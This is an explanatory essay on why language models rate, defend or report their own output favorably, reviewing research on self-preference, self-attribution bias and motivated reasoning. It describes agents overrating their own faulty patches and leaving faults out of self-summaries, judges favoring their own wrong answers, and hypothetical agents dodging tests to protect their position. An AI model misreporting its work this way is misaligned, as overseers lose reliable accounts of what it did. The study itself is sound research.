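# Why language models favor their own outputs: text prediction or self-defense

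## What it means for a model to favor its own output

A large language model produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers also use these models to evaluate text and code, often the model's own. A model in that role may show self-favoring, which means it treats its own output more favorably than the same output, or equally good output, from another source, whether in rating, keeping, defending or reporting it. Researchers disagree about why this happens.

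Suppose a programmer gives a bug report to a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. A function that exports customer records crashes when the input file is empty or contains only a header row. The agent writes a patch that returns early if the file is zero bytes, but a header-only file still crashes the function. The programmer doesn't notice and, in the same conversation, asks the agent to rate the patch's correctness from 1 to 10, where 9 or 10 means it should pass all tests. The agent gives it a 9 and explains that the patch handles empty input. Later the programmer opens a new conversation with the same model, pastes in the bug report and the same patch, labeled "a proposed code patch", and asks for a rating on the same scale. The model gives it a 3 and points out the header-only crash.

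The episode is illustrative, but its two ways of asking are based on real prompts. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) used similar formats to study how models rate their own work. The patch is identical in both conversations, and the same model wrote it. In the first conversation, the patch appears in the model's turn, right after the work that led up to it. In the second, it appears in the programmer's message, with no history. Any of these differences might explain the six-point gap, and telling which ones do requires some knowledge of how a model generates text.

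### How a model generates text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by assigning a probability to every possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Actual models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77. Each prediction therefore depends on both the prompt and what the model has already generated in reply.

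The software turns each token into an index number before the model processes it. A given token has the same number whether a person typed it or the model generated it, so the number doesn't show who wrote it. To treat a passage as its own work, a model must rely on markers around the passage, a statement such as "you wrote this", the work that precedes it, or wording typical of the model.

The context window is the stretch of text that a model can take into account at one time. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had room for 1,024 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*; recent models have room for hundreds of thousands. Text inside the window can affect the next token. Beyond that, the model has only its weights, the numbers that training has set, and a conversation does not change them. When the conversation ends, as Jurafsky and Martin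 point out, whatever the model learned in it vanishes. In the second conversation, then, the model had no memory of writing the patch. (Some products copy notes from earlier sessions into new ones, which would alter the case.)

Chat systems format the context as a dialogue, with markers separating user turns, which hold what the person wrote, from assistant turns, which hold the model's replies. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a reply as the model's completion of an assistant turn. But someone else can also write text in an assistant turn, called a prefill, which then appears to be the model's own. In one of the paper's examples, the opening words of a reply by Claude Opus 4 were a prefill about a secret goal that it should be careful not to reveal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a common goal of AI villains in fiction.

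Prefilling makes it possible to separate a text's position in the conversation from its origin. Text is on-policy if the model now judging it generated it, and off-policy if it came from another model or a person. Another model's patch can be placed in the assistant turn, and the model's own patch can appear in a user turn, as it did in the second conversation above. Khullar and colleagues varied position and origin independently for this reason. In practice, the distinction between on-policy and off-policy text is slightly blurred, because many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. If the software drops that reasoning from the later context, even a genuine reply returns without part of what produced it.

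Post-training also shapes a chat model's replies. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of web text, then train it further on instructions paired with good responses, on preferences between rival replies, and on problems whose answers a program can check. Marks and colleagues think of post-training as refining a character, the Assistant, whose lines the model predicts much as it would predict those of a character in a story. They are unsure how complete this picture is. Still, their distinction between the model and the character shows that "its own output" can mean either text the model generated or text attributed to the Assistant. The model generated the patch that the programmer pasted into a new conversation, but nothing in that conversation attributes it to the Assistant. When a human writes a prefill, the text appears to be the Assistant's, although the model generated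 none of it. A study of self-favoring has to specify which meaning it is testing.

### Perplexity

Some text is easier for a model to predict than other text. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token) )

Here p(token) is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it, the logarithm is natural, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Low perplexity means the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens.

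A text of three tokens might have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Their logarithms are about −0.693, −1.386 and −0.693, which add up to −2.773. Dividing by three and changing the sign gives 0.924, so the perplexity is exp(0.924), or about 2.52. Jurafsky and Martin write the same quantity as the inverse of the text's probability, adjusted for length by taking the N-th root. This gives the same result, since the three probabilities multiply to 1/16 and the cube root of 16 is about 2.52. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about two and a half equally likely tokens. A single unlikely token can raise the perplexity considerably. If the middle token had a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would be about 7.4.

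Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. In *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin score the sequence "red red red red blue" with two toy models whose vocabulary is three color words. The sequence has a perplexity of 3 under the model that gives each color equal probability, and 1.89 under the model that gives red a probability of 0.8. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so one cannot safely compare the perplexities of two models that split it differently. It is safer to compare several texts scored by one model.

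A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model because the model generated it by picking mostly high-probability tokens. The probabilities the model assigns when scoring the text are closest to those it assigned when generating it if the same prompt precedes the text, because each token's probability depends on what came before. Plenty of other text also has low perplexity, such as a standard software license, a proverb, or the output of a closely related model. Low perplexity doesn't make a text true either, since a common misconception in familiar words may well be easier to predict than an unfamiliar correction.

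### Four behaviors under one name

Discussions of self-favoring often run together four behaviors that call for different tests.

A model acting as a judge can prefer its own text, for example by picking its own summary of a news article over another. That choice alone doesn't show bias, because its summary might be better. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) therefore defines self-preference as a judge scoring its own output higher than texts that human annotators consider equal in quality. Other studies might use a different standard, such as tests that a program must pass, but the standard has to come from outside the judge. Even then, the judge may not be treating its own text specially. Khullar and colleagues note that developers train different values into their models, and a judge could rank its own text higher because it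 meets the values that the judge applies to every text.

Sticking to an earlier answer is a separate way for a model to favor its own output. For example, a model picks option B in a multiple-choice question, then receives evidence for option C, and stays with B. Some persistence is reasonable, since whatever made B look likely at first still applies. The model favors its earlier answer if it keeps B more often than it would choose B after seeing the same evidence without having answered first. This test compares the model with itself, so it doesn't require output from another author.

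The patch episode shows a model rating its own action leniently. Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias and isolate it by keeping the action fixed and changing only how the prompt presents it. The model rates the action in the same reply that produced it, in a later reply, or in a new conversation where the action appears in a user turn. A model can have this bias without self-preference, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a judge might treat all authors equally but score an item more leniently when it appears in the judge's own turn. A judge that favors its own prose over other people's might still give each piece the same score wherever it appears in the conversation.

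Finally, an agent can report its own work favorably. At the end of the job, the agent gives the programmer a self-summary, a short account of what it did. It reports that the crash on empty files is fixed and the existing tests pass. This may all be true, but it leaves out the header-only file. A self-summary has no score to compare with another, and much depends on what the agent mentions at all, so the summary has to be judged against the record of what the agent did. Lenient rating can contribute to the omission, because an agent that has rated its patch as correct has no fault to disclose. But an agent can also leave out a fault that it identified in its working notes, which would be more worrying. A single experiment seldom covers both cases.

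### The question and its practical stakes

The simplest explanations of these behaviors don't depend on who wrote the text. In the familiarity account, which *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) attributes to Wataoka and colleagues, judges score low-perplexity text higher whoever wrote it. In the conditioning account, words already in the context make consistent words more likely to follow. Familiarity comes from the weights, so it can affect how a judge scores new text in a fresh conversation, while conditioning works only while the earlier text remains in the context. In the patch episode, the code should be about equally familiar in both conversations, so familiarity alone would not easily explain a 9 in one and a 3 in the other. Conditioning would explain the difference more easily, since only the first conversation contains the agent's work leading up to the patch.

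A model that identified the patch as its own, or that had some stake in defending it, might produce the same two ratings. In a LessWrong discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, one reader suggested an intermediate possibility, that the model is successfully simulating a human frailty. It would then appear to defend its work even though it may have no stake in it.

Do the ease of predicting familiar text and the influence of words already in the context fully explain why a language model favors its own output, or does the model also represent itself as the author and perhaps act to protect what it did?

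The answer bears on how far anyone can trust a model's account of itself, and developers already rely on such accounts. Khullar and colleagues list coding agents that review their own proposed changes, assistants that decide whether their own next action is safe, and systems that have a model approve its output before a user sees it. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt from *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026)

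 for use after a coding agent submits a patch. The agent is to assume that the patch is wrong, reread every region it edited "with fresh eyes", and work out the correct result from the bug report before looking again at what the code returns. Whether such a request can succeed depends on the cause of the leniency. If the cause is text in the context, asking for fresh eyes leaves that text where it was, and moving the patch to a new conversation is the better remedy. A new conversation would do little against familiarity, because the weights are the same there; a judge from a different model family might help, provided that its tastes differ. And if a model were protecting its record, a new conversation would help only as long as the model failed to recognize its own work, and its summaries would deserve the suspicion that people give to testimony from an interested party.

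## What would count as a motive or a self-model

Five explanations of self-favoring differ on whether the model must represent itself as an author and whether it must have a goal. A self-model is an internal representation of the system as the author of certain outputs, which the system uses when it judges or acts. A model that can identify its own patch when asked, but does not use that knowledge when rating patches, has no self-model that affects its ratings. A goal is a state that makes the system choose outputs because they lead to a result, so that it would choose different outputs if those led to the result instead.

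### Five explanations

Neither the familiarity account nor the conditioning account requires a self-model or a goal. In the familiarity account, judges favor low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it. In the conditioning account, text already in the context makes later text more likely to agree with it. For example, once the words "this handles empty input" are in the conversation, a rating of 9 is a more likely continuation than a 3, and it would be just as likely if the programmer had typed those words.

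In authorship inference, a model treats "I produced this" as information about the output, without having a goal of protecting it. Suppose 80% of a model's own patches are correct, compared with 50% of patches from unknown sources. Before the model reads a patch, the odds that it is correct are 4 to 1 if the patch is its own and 1 to 1 if it is a stranger's. If the patch has a feature that is twice as common in faulty patches as in correct ones, the odds halve, to 2 to 1 (67%) for its own patch and 1 to 2 (33%) for the stranger's. The model gives the same code two different ratings without making a mistake. If it overestimates its track record, it will be too lenient toward its own patches, but because of a false belief. Authorship inference therefore requires a self-model but no goal beyond rating accurately.

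A trained habit of favorable reporting is a tendency, learned in post-training, to describe finished work in favorable terms. It could arise if the people or programs that scored replies tended to prefer reports of success to lists of unresolved problems. The model would then write that the crash is fixed and the tests pass whenever a conversation resembles the end of a coding job. The habit doesn't require a self-model, because the format of the conversation alone can trigger it. It doesn't require a goal either, because the model need not represent the reward that shaped the habit, and it reports favorably even when candor would serve it better.

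Motivated defense means that a model favors its output in order to protect itself, its record or its position. This requires the model to have that goal and enough of a self-model to tell what it is protecting. Authorship inference also depends on the model knowing which outputs are its own, so evidence that a model recognizes its own text does not favor either explanation over the other. Several of the five explanations can also operate at once. For example, familiar wording might raise a score, and a reporting habit might raise it further. An experiment that confirms one explanation therefore need not refute the rest.

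### The argument from next-token prediction

A common reply to any talk of motives is that a language model only predicts the next token. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A language model produces every reply by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens, given the text in its context.
2. So every pattern in its replies, including self-favoring, has a complete explanation in terms of its weights and its context.
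3. If a pattern has a complete explanation of that kind, no motive explains it.
4. So no motive explains self-favoring.

Premise 1 is true, though "prediction" can mislead. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as estimating which tokens would come next if the text came from the same distribution as the public internet. This description refers to a base model, which has not yet been post-trained. After post-training, the probabilities also reflect which replies earned reward, so they no longer simply estimate what people on the internet would write. Premise 2 follows from premise 1, except that tokens are picked partly by chance.

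The problem is premise 3. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, point out that the context window is "a fact, not a rival hypothesis", because it underlies every effect in a language model. They were criticizing a study in which GPT-4o's ratings of Vladimir Putin shifted after it wrote an essay about him. That study had treated the influence of context as a rival explanation to something like human selfhood. But for the same reason, citing the context window cannot count against a motive in any particular case. Every sentence a person speaks also has a complete explanation in nerve cells and muscles, and nobody concludes that people never speak in self-defense. The same reasoning applies to a navigation program, which has no mind. Machine instructions and map data account for every turn it recommends, yet the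 destination explains why it recommends a different turn when a road closes.

Predicting text can even require representing motives. Marks and colleagues gave a base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model had to represent what David wanted and use it to predict the next words. This doesn't mean the model wanted the job, but it does show that a motive can be part of the process that predicts tokens.

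A more modest argument from Cummins and colleagues seems right. Language models respond strongly to arbitrary details of formatting and wording, and nobody needs a self to explain those effects. Anyone who proposes a motive therefore needs experimental evidence that separates self-favoring from ordinary sensitivity to the prompt. Cummins and colleagues also argue more directly that a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, because all of it becomes tokens in one context. That does not follow, because the markers that separate the turns are also tokens, and a model could use them. Cummins and colleagues have better evidence in the Putin ratings, which followed the essay's slant even when the user supplied the essay.

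The conditioning account can be tested in this way only if it makes a narrow claim, such as that earlier text pulls later text toward agreement regardless of who wrote it. Swapping the authors could show that this claim is false. It could not disprove the broader claim that the context caused the output, because that is true of everything a model writes.

### From human-like behavior to a human-like motive

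A model that defends its past work isn't necessarily protecting something like self-esteem, even though people often defend theirs for that reason. The model learned from text in which people constantly defend their work, so it could reproduce the behavior without whatever produces it in people.

Marks and colleagues collected cases where a model's first-person statements were plainly untrue of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes reported running code on its own MacBook Pro. A model that writes "I stand by my patch" may also be repeating human habits of speech, so the sentence alone is weak evidence that the model has a stake in the patch.

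Such behavior is still some evidence of a motive, because a system with a motive would probably behave this way too. But the evidence is weak, because a system trained on human writing is likely to behave this way even without one.

### The human precedent

Even for humans, the inference is less secure than it looks. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs, attitudes and actions conflict, and that this discomfort motivates them to restore consistency. In the best-known experiment, from 1959, participants spent a long session turning pegs on a board. The experimenter then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the task more highly than those who got $20. On Festinger's theory, $1, unlike $20, was too little to justify the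 lie, so the participants who got it resolved the conflict by deciding that the task had not been so bad.

Daryl Bem explained Festinger's result without appealing to discomfort. In Bem's self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, as an outsider would. An observer who sees someone praise a task for $20 attributes the praise to the money, but if the payment is only $1, the observer concludes that the person rather liked the task. Participants draw the same conclusion about themselves, and need no motive to do so. By analogy, a model might favor its own output because it is defending its work, as in Festinger's account, or because it draws an inference from having produced it, as in Bem's.

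Psychologists spent years looking for an experiment that would decide between Festinger's dissonance theory and Bem's self-perception theory. In two experiments, from 1972 and 1973, researchers reminded some participants of their original opinion before or after they wrote an essay against it. The researchers reasoned that if Festinger was right, the reminder would increase dissonance and so produce more attitude change. If Bem was right, it would produce less, because participants who saw their own opinion clearly would have less need to infer it. One experiment favored Bem and the other favored Festinger. But Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, showed that the predictions could be swapped. A dissonance theorist can say that a vivid opinion resists change. A self-perception theorist can say that an act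 against a known opinion is especially revealing, as when a priest with a record of opposing abortion joins a demonstration in favor of it. When a result was unexpected, supporters of either theory revised how they applied it, but never the theory itself. Greenwald thought physiological measurements might still provide a real test of dissonance theory.

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the problem on a language model, using simulated participants built on Google's Gemma 2. One version, based on Festinger's theory, listed the character's attitudes and beliefs at each step, looked for conflicts, recorded discomfort if it found a serious one, and chose a way to resolve it. Another followed Elliot Aronson, who limited dissonance to threats to a person's view of themselves as moral or competent. The version based on Bem used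 only three questions: what kind of person the character was, what kind of situation this was, and what such a person would do in it.

The participants rated household products on an eight-point scale, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and rated them again. The chosen product's rating rose by 1.18 points in the Festinger version, 1.55 in the Aronson version and 1.45 in the Bem version, compared with 0.20 when Gemma 2 ran without any of these procedures. The results show that one underlying model can produce the same shift with or without a step for discomfort. They do not support any of the three as a theory of people, because Matyas and colleagues had tuned the procedures until they reproduced the classic results.

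Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi described the general form of this difficulty in 1982. Mitchell and Tetlock (2025) restated it in *Psychological elitism*, writing that a motive-based account can compete with every cognitive account of judgment, and that experiments rarely rule out all but one account. Tetlock and Levi had called for evidence of effects that only a motive would produce, such as bodily arousal and negative feeling when people meet unwelcome information, or differences in how long and how selectively they process it. Kruglanski (2001), in *Motivation and Social Cognition*, was more hopeful, judging that such evidence had since been found. The two positions are compatible, because evidence of arousal can show that motives affect some judgments without showing which of the many disputed findings they explain.

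Anderson and Slusher (1986) followed Tetlock and Levi's suggestion to model the process precisely instead of pitting motives against cognition. In their model, a motive influences which knowledge a person draws on, and that knowledge shapes how the person explains a success or failure. This also seems the better strategy for language models. They have no obvious counterpart to a racing pulse, and an expression of distress in a reply is just more text. But researchers can inspect a model's internal states and rerun the same case many times with one detail changed, which Festinger could not do.

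### Marks of a motive

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. The definition can be applied to a machine because it leaves open how the mind represents that wish or preference. The paper also distinguishes accuracy goals, which favor whatever conclusion is correct, from directional goals, which favor a particular conclusion. Four kinds of evidence would suggest that a model has a directional goal.

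One sign of a motive would be that the model's ratings change when its own position depends on them. Higher stakes alone may only make it more careful. In the studies that Kunda reviews, raising the cost of a wrong judgment usually had that effect on people, and participants who expected to justify themselves to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Telling an agent that a bad patch could bring down a hospital's servers would therefore test its care. To test for defense, the programmer could say in one conversation that the company replaces agents whose patches get low ratings, and in another that it replaces agents that overrate their patches. A model that protects its position should become lenient in the first case and strict in the second, while a habit of favorable reporting would produce leniency in both. The programmer should also make the same two announcements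 when the model rates another agent's patch, with that agent's position at risk. If the ratings change just as much, the model is probably responding to a hint about which answer is wanted.

A motive should also lead an agent to try different means to the same end. Kunda argues that people search for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they find one. Someone who loses one justification may therefore look for another. If an automatic test now sets a rating, so that an agent can no longer inflate it, the agent might choose an easier test, declare the header-only file outside the scope of the job, or leave the failure out of its report. These actions have the same result but share few words, so they are hard to explain by the influence of earlier text. A sincere false belief that the patch is correct could lead to some of the same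 actions, so this sign is more convincing when the agent has already identified the fault in its notes.

Selective treatment of evidence has been tested most directly. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, distinguishes three possible effects of changing a problem's description but not its numbers. A framing effect is any resulting change in the analysis or conclusion. In Bayesian reasoning, the agent tries to be accurate by combining its prior belief with the data, which moves its conclusion toward that belief. In motivated reasoning, the agent selects or evaluates evidence to favor the conclusion its prior belief supports. Bayesian and motivated reasoning can lead to the same conclusion, so Yang examined the steps agents took to reach their conclusions.

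In the medical task, four agents analyzed 20,000 synthetic health records to judge whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The records described the exposure as alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others. All four agents had earlier rated alcohol as the more likely cause. The data contained a real harm, which a correct analysis recovered, but also adjusting for follow-up visits and medication after the exposure made the harm look smaller. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, preferred this flawed analysis in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs. Yang then built data with no real harm, in which the same flawed adjustment created a false one. GLM-5.2 now preferred the flawed analysis in 20% of alcohol runs and no vaccine runs. In both designs, it chose the flawed analysis more often when the result fit its earlier rating. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the flawed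 analysis in 66% of vaccine runs and 6% of alcohol runs in the original design, but never in the reversed one. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred it in either design.

Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning because a fixed belief about how alcohol or vaccines work would not make an agent switch methods when the data reverse. But a more flexible Bayesian might switch, since an analyst who is unsure which adjustment is right has some reason to trust the one that gives the more plausible answer. If so, clearer instructions should remove most of the difference. When Yang told GLM-5.2 exactly which effect to estimate and which variables came after the exposure, the gap between alcohol and vaccine runs in how often it found harm fell only from 88 to 54 percentage points. The remaining gap is harder to explain by honest uncertainty. But the goal, if there is one, would be to protect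 a belief about medicine, not the agent's own output. To test for self-favoring, one could keep the patch and test results fixed, vary whose patch it is, and count how often the agent reruns or disputes failing tests and how often it does so for passing tests.

The remaining mark is persistence when surface cues disappear. An experimenter can paraphrase the patch to make its wording unfamiliar, remove the label, and move the patch to a new conversation. If the leniency disappears at one of these steps, the cue removed at that step explains much of it. If the leniency survives all of them, familiarity and conditioning become weaker explanations. Authorship inference could still explain it, provided the model can tell from the approach to the problem that the patch is its own. For the same reason, the leniency disappearing is evidence against motivated defense only if the model still recognizes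 its work.

No single sign is decisive, but leniency would be hard to explain without a goal if it rose and fell with the model's own interests, took a new form when an old one was blocked, and affected how the model handled evidence. The absence of bias in easy cases would prove less because, if Kunda's constraint applies to models, a motivated agent would concede an obvious failure and be lenient where the evidence is ambiguous.

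### Whether a character's motive counts

Even if a model passed these tests, one could argue that it was only playing a character who defends itself. Shanahan and colleagues develop this view by separating the simulator, which is the language model together with the software that picks its tokens, from the characters it can produce, which they call simulacra. The simulator has no beliefs or goals, but a character can appear to have them. Science fiction has many AI systems that attack humans to protect themselves, and a suitable prompt will lead a model to play one.

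They use the game of twenty questions to show how loosely a model may hold a position. A model asked to think of an object without naming it doesn't have to choose one. It can simply give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. A model that writes hidden notes could record its choice. Similarly, a model that defends its patch may have had no reason for its rating until the programmer asked for one, and then produced a reason that fit.

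The motive of such a character should count in explaining why a model favors its output, as long as it affects what the system does as a motive would. If a representation of what the character wants to protect leads the system to select evidence and hide faults, the effect on the programmer is the same as if the system were acting for itself. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role-play has real effects, for instance through email, the distinction between acting for itself and playing at it looks "a little moot". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids the dispute by describing the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A quasi-desire to protect one's record would be enough for motivated defense, whether or not anything feels it.

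What a motive would protect depends on whether it belongs to the character or to the underlying model. A character's motive should protect whatever the conversation attributes to the character, including a prefill that a human wrote. It should weaken if the prompt describes a character who enjoys finding its own mistakes. Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent with a conversation's thread of memory. On that view, a patch from another conversation would be someone else's work unless the new conversation presents it as the character's own. A motive that belonged to the underlying model should survive a change of character, and might extend to anything the model recognized as its own output. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the underlying model has such agency. The possibilities they describe range from a model that plays the Assistant for its own purposes to one that resembles a simulation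 engine, which has no purposes and only works out what the Assistant would do. Shanahan and colleagues firmly hold the simulation view, but they wrote in 2023 about base models, and the case is less clear for models that have since been trained extensively on the outcomes of their actions.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below concern a model that has overrated text in its own turn. Each intervention changes one thing and leaves the rest of the context in place. Matching perplexity means comparing the text with an equally good one that is just as easy for the model to predict. Swapping in another model's text means replacing the text in the assistant turn, without telling the model, with one of equal quality that supports the same verdict. Raising the stakes means giving a low rating a downside for the model.

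Authorship inference and motivated defense predict nearly the same results until the stakes change, so it will be hard to distinguish them with experiments that vary only labels, positions and texts. The predictions also hold only for strict versions of the explanations. If a conditioning account allowed the words "you wrote this" to make a model imitate how people talk about their own work, it could explain any effect of a label, much as Festinger's and Bem's theories could each explain the other's results.

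| Explanation | Matching perplexity | Changing the author label | Moving text between turns | Swapping in another model's text | Raising the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Favoring disappears | No change | No change | Favoring falls if the new text has higher perplexity | No change |
| Conditioning | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Authorship inference | Favoring remains if other signs of authorship do | Rating follows the label, up or down with the named author's presumed reliability | Favoring falls in the user turn, unless the model still identifies the text as its own | Favoring remains if the model takes the text for its own | No added leniency |
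| Trained habit of favorable reporting | No change | No change, unless training tied the habit to such labels | Favoring falls if the assistant turn triggers the habit | No change | No change |
| Motivated defense | Favoring remains if the model recognizes its work | Favoring follows the label if the model believes it | Favoring falls in the user turn, unless the model recognizes its work | Favoring remains if the model takes the text for its own | Favoring grows, mainly where the evidence is ambiguous |

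## Judges rating text with no author named

The simplest way to test for self-preference is to show a judge two texts in a fresh conversation, without saying who wrote them, and ask which is better. The context then holds none of the judge's earlier work, so conditioning on that work can't explain the result. If the judge still picks its own text too often, it may favor familiar wording, or it may have recognized the text as its own. Several studies had reported self-preference by 2023, and two papers proposed these explanations in 2024. Since then, much of the work has tried to determine how much self-preference there was to explain.

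### Recognition and preference rise together

Researchers first noticed judges preferring their own text when they began using language models to score benchmarks. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked whether judges prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles from XSUM, where a summary is one sentence, and CNN/DailyMail, where it is a few short highlights. Each model then saw an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary it preferred, and a separate prompt asked which it had written. The score for each question is the average probability the model gave its own summary across both orders of presentation, so 0.5 means no preference or no recognition.

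On XSUM, GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognizing its own summaries and 0.71 for preferring them. On CNN/DailyMail, it scored 0.75 and 0.91. Human annotators also preferred GPT-4's summaries, but in only 57% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 and 63% with Llama 2. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries seemed larger than the difference in quality.

To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues gave judges further training (fine-tuning) in recognizing their own summaries, then measured preference again. After training on 500 XSUM articles, GPT-3.5's recognition score on other XSUM articles rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference score rose from 0.58 to 0.90, although none of the training examples involved judging quality. Llama 2's results were less consistent, and the same training left its XSUM recognition score at 0.45. Across all the fine-tuned models, however, the relationship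 between the two scores was close to linear.

Fine-tuning might have produced this line for reasons unrelated to recognition. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies of the judges to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. These copies fell on the same line, which the researchers took as evidence against such side effects. But GPT-3.5 trained to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary scored 0.17 for recognition on that collection and 0.19 for preference, probably because it kept choosing by length whichever question it got. All of these prompts show two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2", so a judge trained on one question may answer the others by the same comparison. If so, a judge trained to spot its own style would also pick that style when asked about quality, without reasoning that the summary must be good because it is its own.

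The design also only partly controlled for summary quality, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged. Their best evidence of real bias was that when two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, their self-preference scores added up to more than 1. This means that on some articles each model preferred its own summary, so at least one of them was wrong.

### Familiar wording

Six months later, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation that doesn't require a judge to recognize its own text. They used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Eight of the models that had written replies then judged the pairs. For each judge, they measured how often it agreed with the human vote when people had preferred its own reply,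 and subtracted how often it agreed when people had preferred the other reply. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when people preferred its reply and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other, a gap of 52 percentage points and the largest of the eight. Three weaker models had slightly negative gaps, which means they undervalued their own replies.

In one case where GPT-4 disagreed with people, the two answers differed little in quality. A user had asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-3.5 gave one. GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it could not see the objects around the user, then gave a similar list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred the one with the disclaimer.

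To test the familiarity account, Wataoka and colleagues computed the judge's perplexity on both replies in each pair and sorted the pairs into bins by the difference. They did this for only six of the judges because they could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. In each bin, they compared how often the judge chose a given reply with how often human voters chose it. Most of the six judges favored the reply with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own reply from pairs that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges treated their own replies and other models' replies about the same. All six had lower average perplexity on their own replies, so a general preference for familiar text would look like a preference for their own.

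This is still the main evidence for the familiarity account, but the perplexity test did not include GPT-4, which had by far the strongest bias. Additional runs with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models helped only a little. Those judges also favored low-perplexity replies more than people did, but Chatbot Arena had no human votes on replies they had written, so the comparison did not cover their own text. No one changed a reply's perplexity while holding everything else fixed. Replies that are easy to predict may also be more conventional or better organized, and the judges may have responded to that.

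Using perplexity to rule out recognition is also a problem, because a judge might recognize its own text by how easy it is to predict. If so, it would sometimes mistake another model's predictable reply for its own and favor it. Comparing replies at equal perplexity would then equalize this sign of authorship too, and the judge would treat its own and other replies alike whichever explanation was true.

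### When the judge deserves to win

A better model should usually prefer its own answers, because they usually are better. Comparing its choices with human votes corrects for this imperfectly. In the pairs that Wataoka and colleagues used to measure GPT-4's bias, people had preferred GPT-4's reply 1,960 times and the other reply 278 times. Many of the 278 may have been close calls or matters of taste, and even an impartial judge might disagree with the human vote on many of them.

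In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided matters of taste by using tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Judges that solved more problems preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three benchmarks, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

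The informative cases are those where exactly one of the two answers is correct. In such cases on MATH500, when the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, preferred its own answer, it was right 96.57% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this legitimate self-preference. When the model was wrong and its rival right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time, which they call harmful self-preference. Both figures can be high because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. If a judge solved 95 of 100 such problems and its rival solved the other 5, the judge could choose its own answer on all 95 and on 4 of the 5. About 96% of those choices would be legitimate, but it would still have chosen its own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

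*Beyond the Surface*, by a separate group (Chen et al., 2025), corrected for the same confound in tasks without checkable answers by using other judges' verdicts as a gold standard. With either method, a judge's preference for its own answer counts as bias only when that answer was worse. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models chose their own answers more often when those answers were worse, especially in mathematics and questions of fact, and saw this as a sign of overconfidence.

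### When the judge cannot tell

Looking only at questions the judge got wrong introduces a new confound. Those questions are probably hard for the judge, so it may misjudge every answer to them, including answers by other models.

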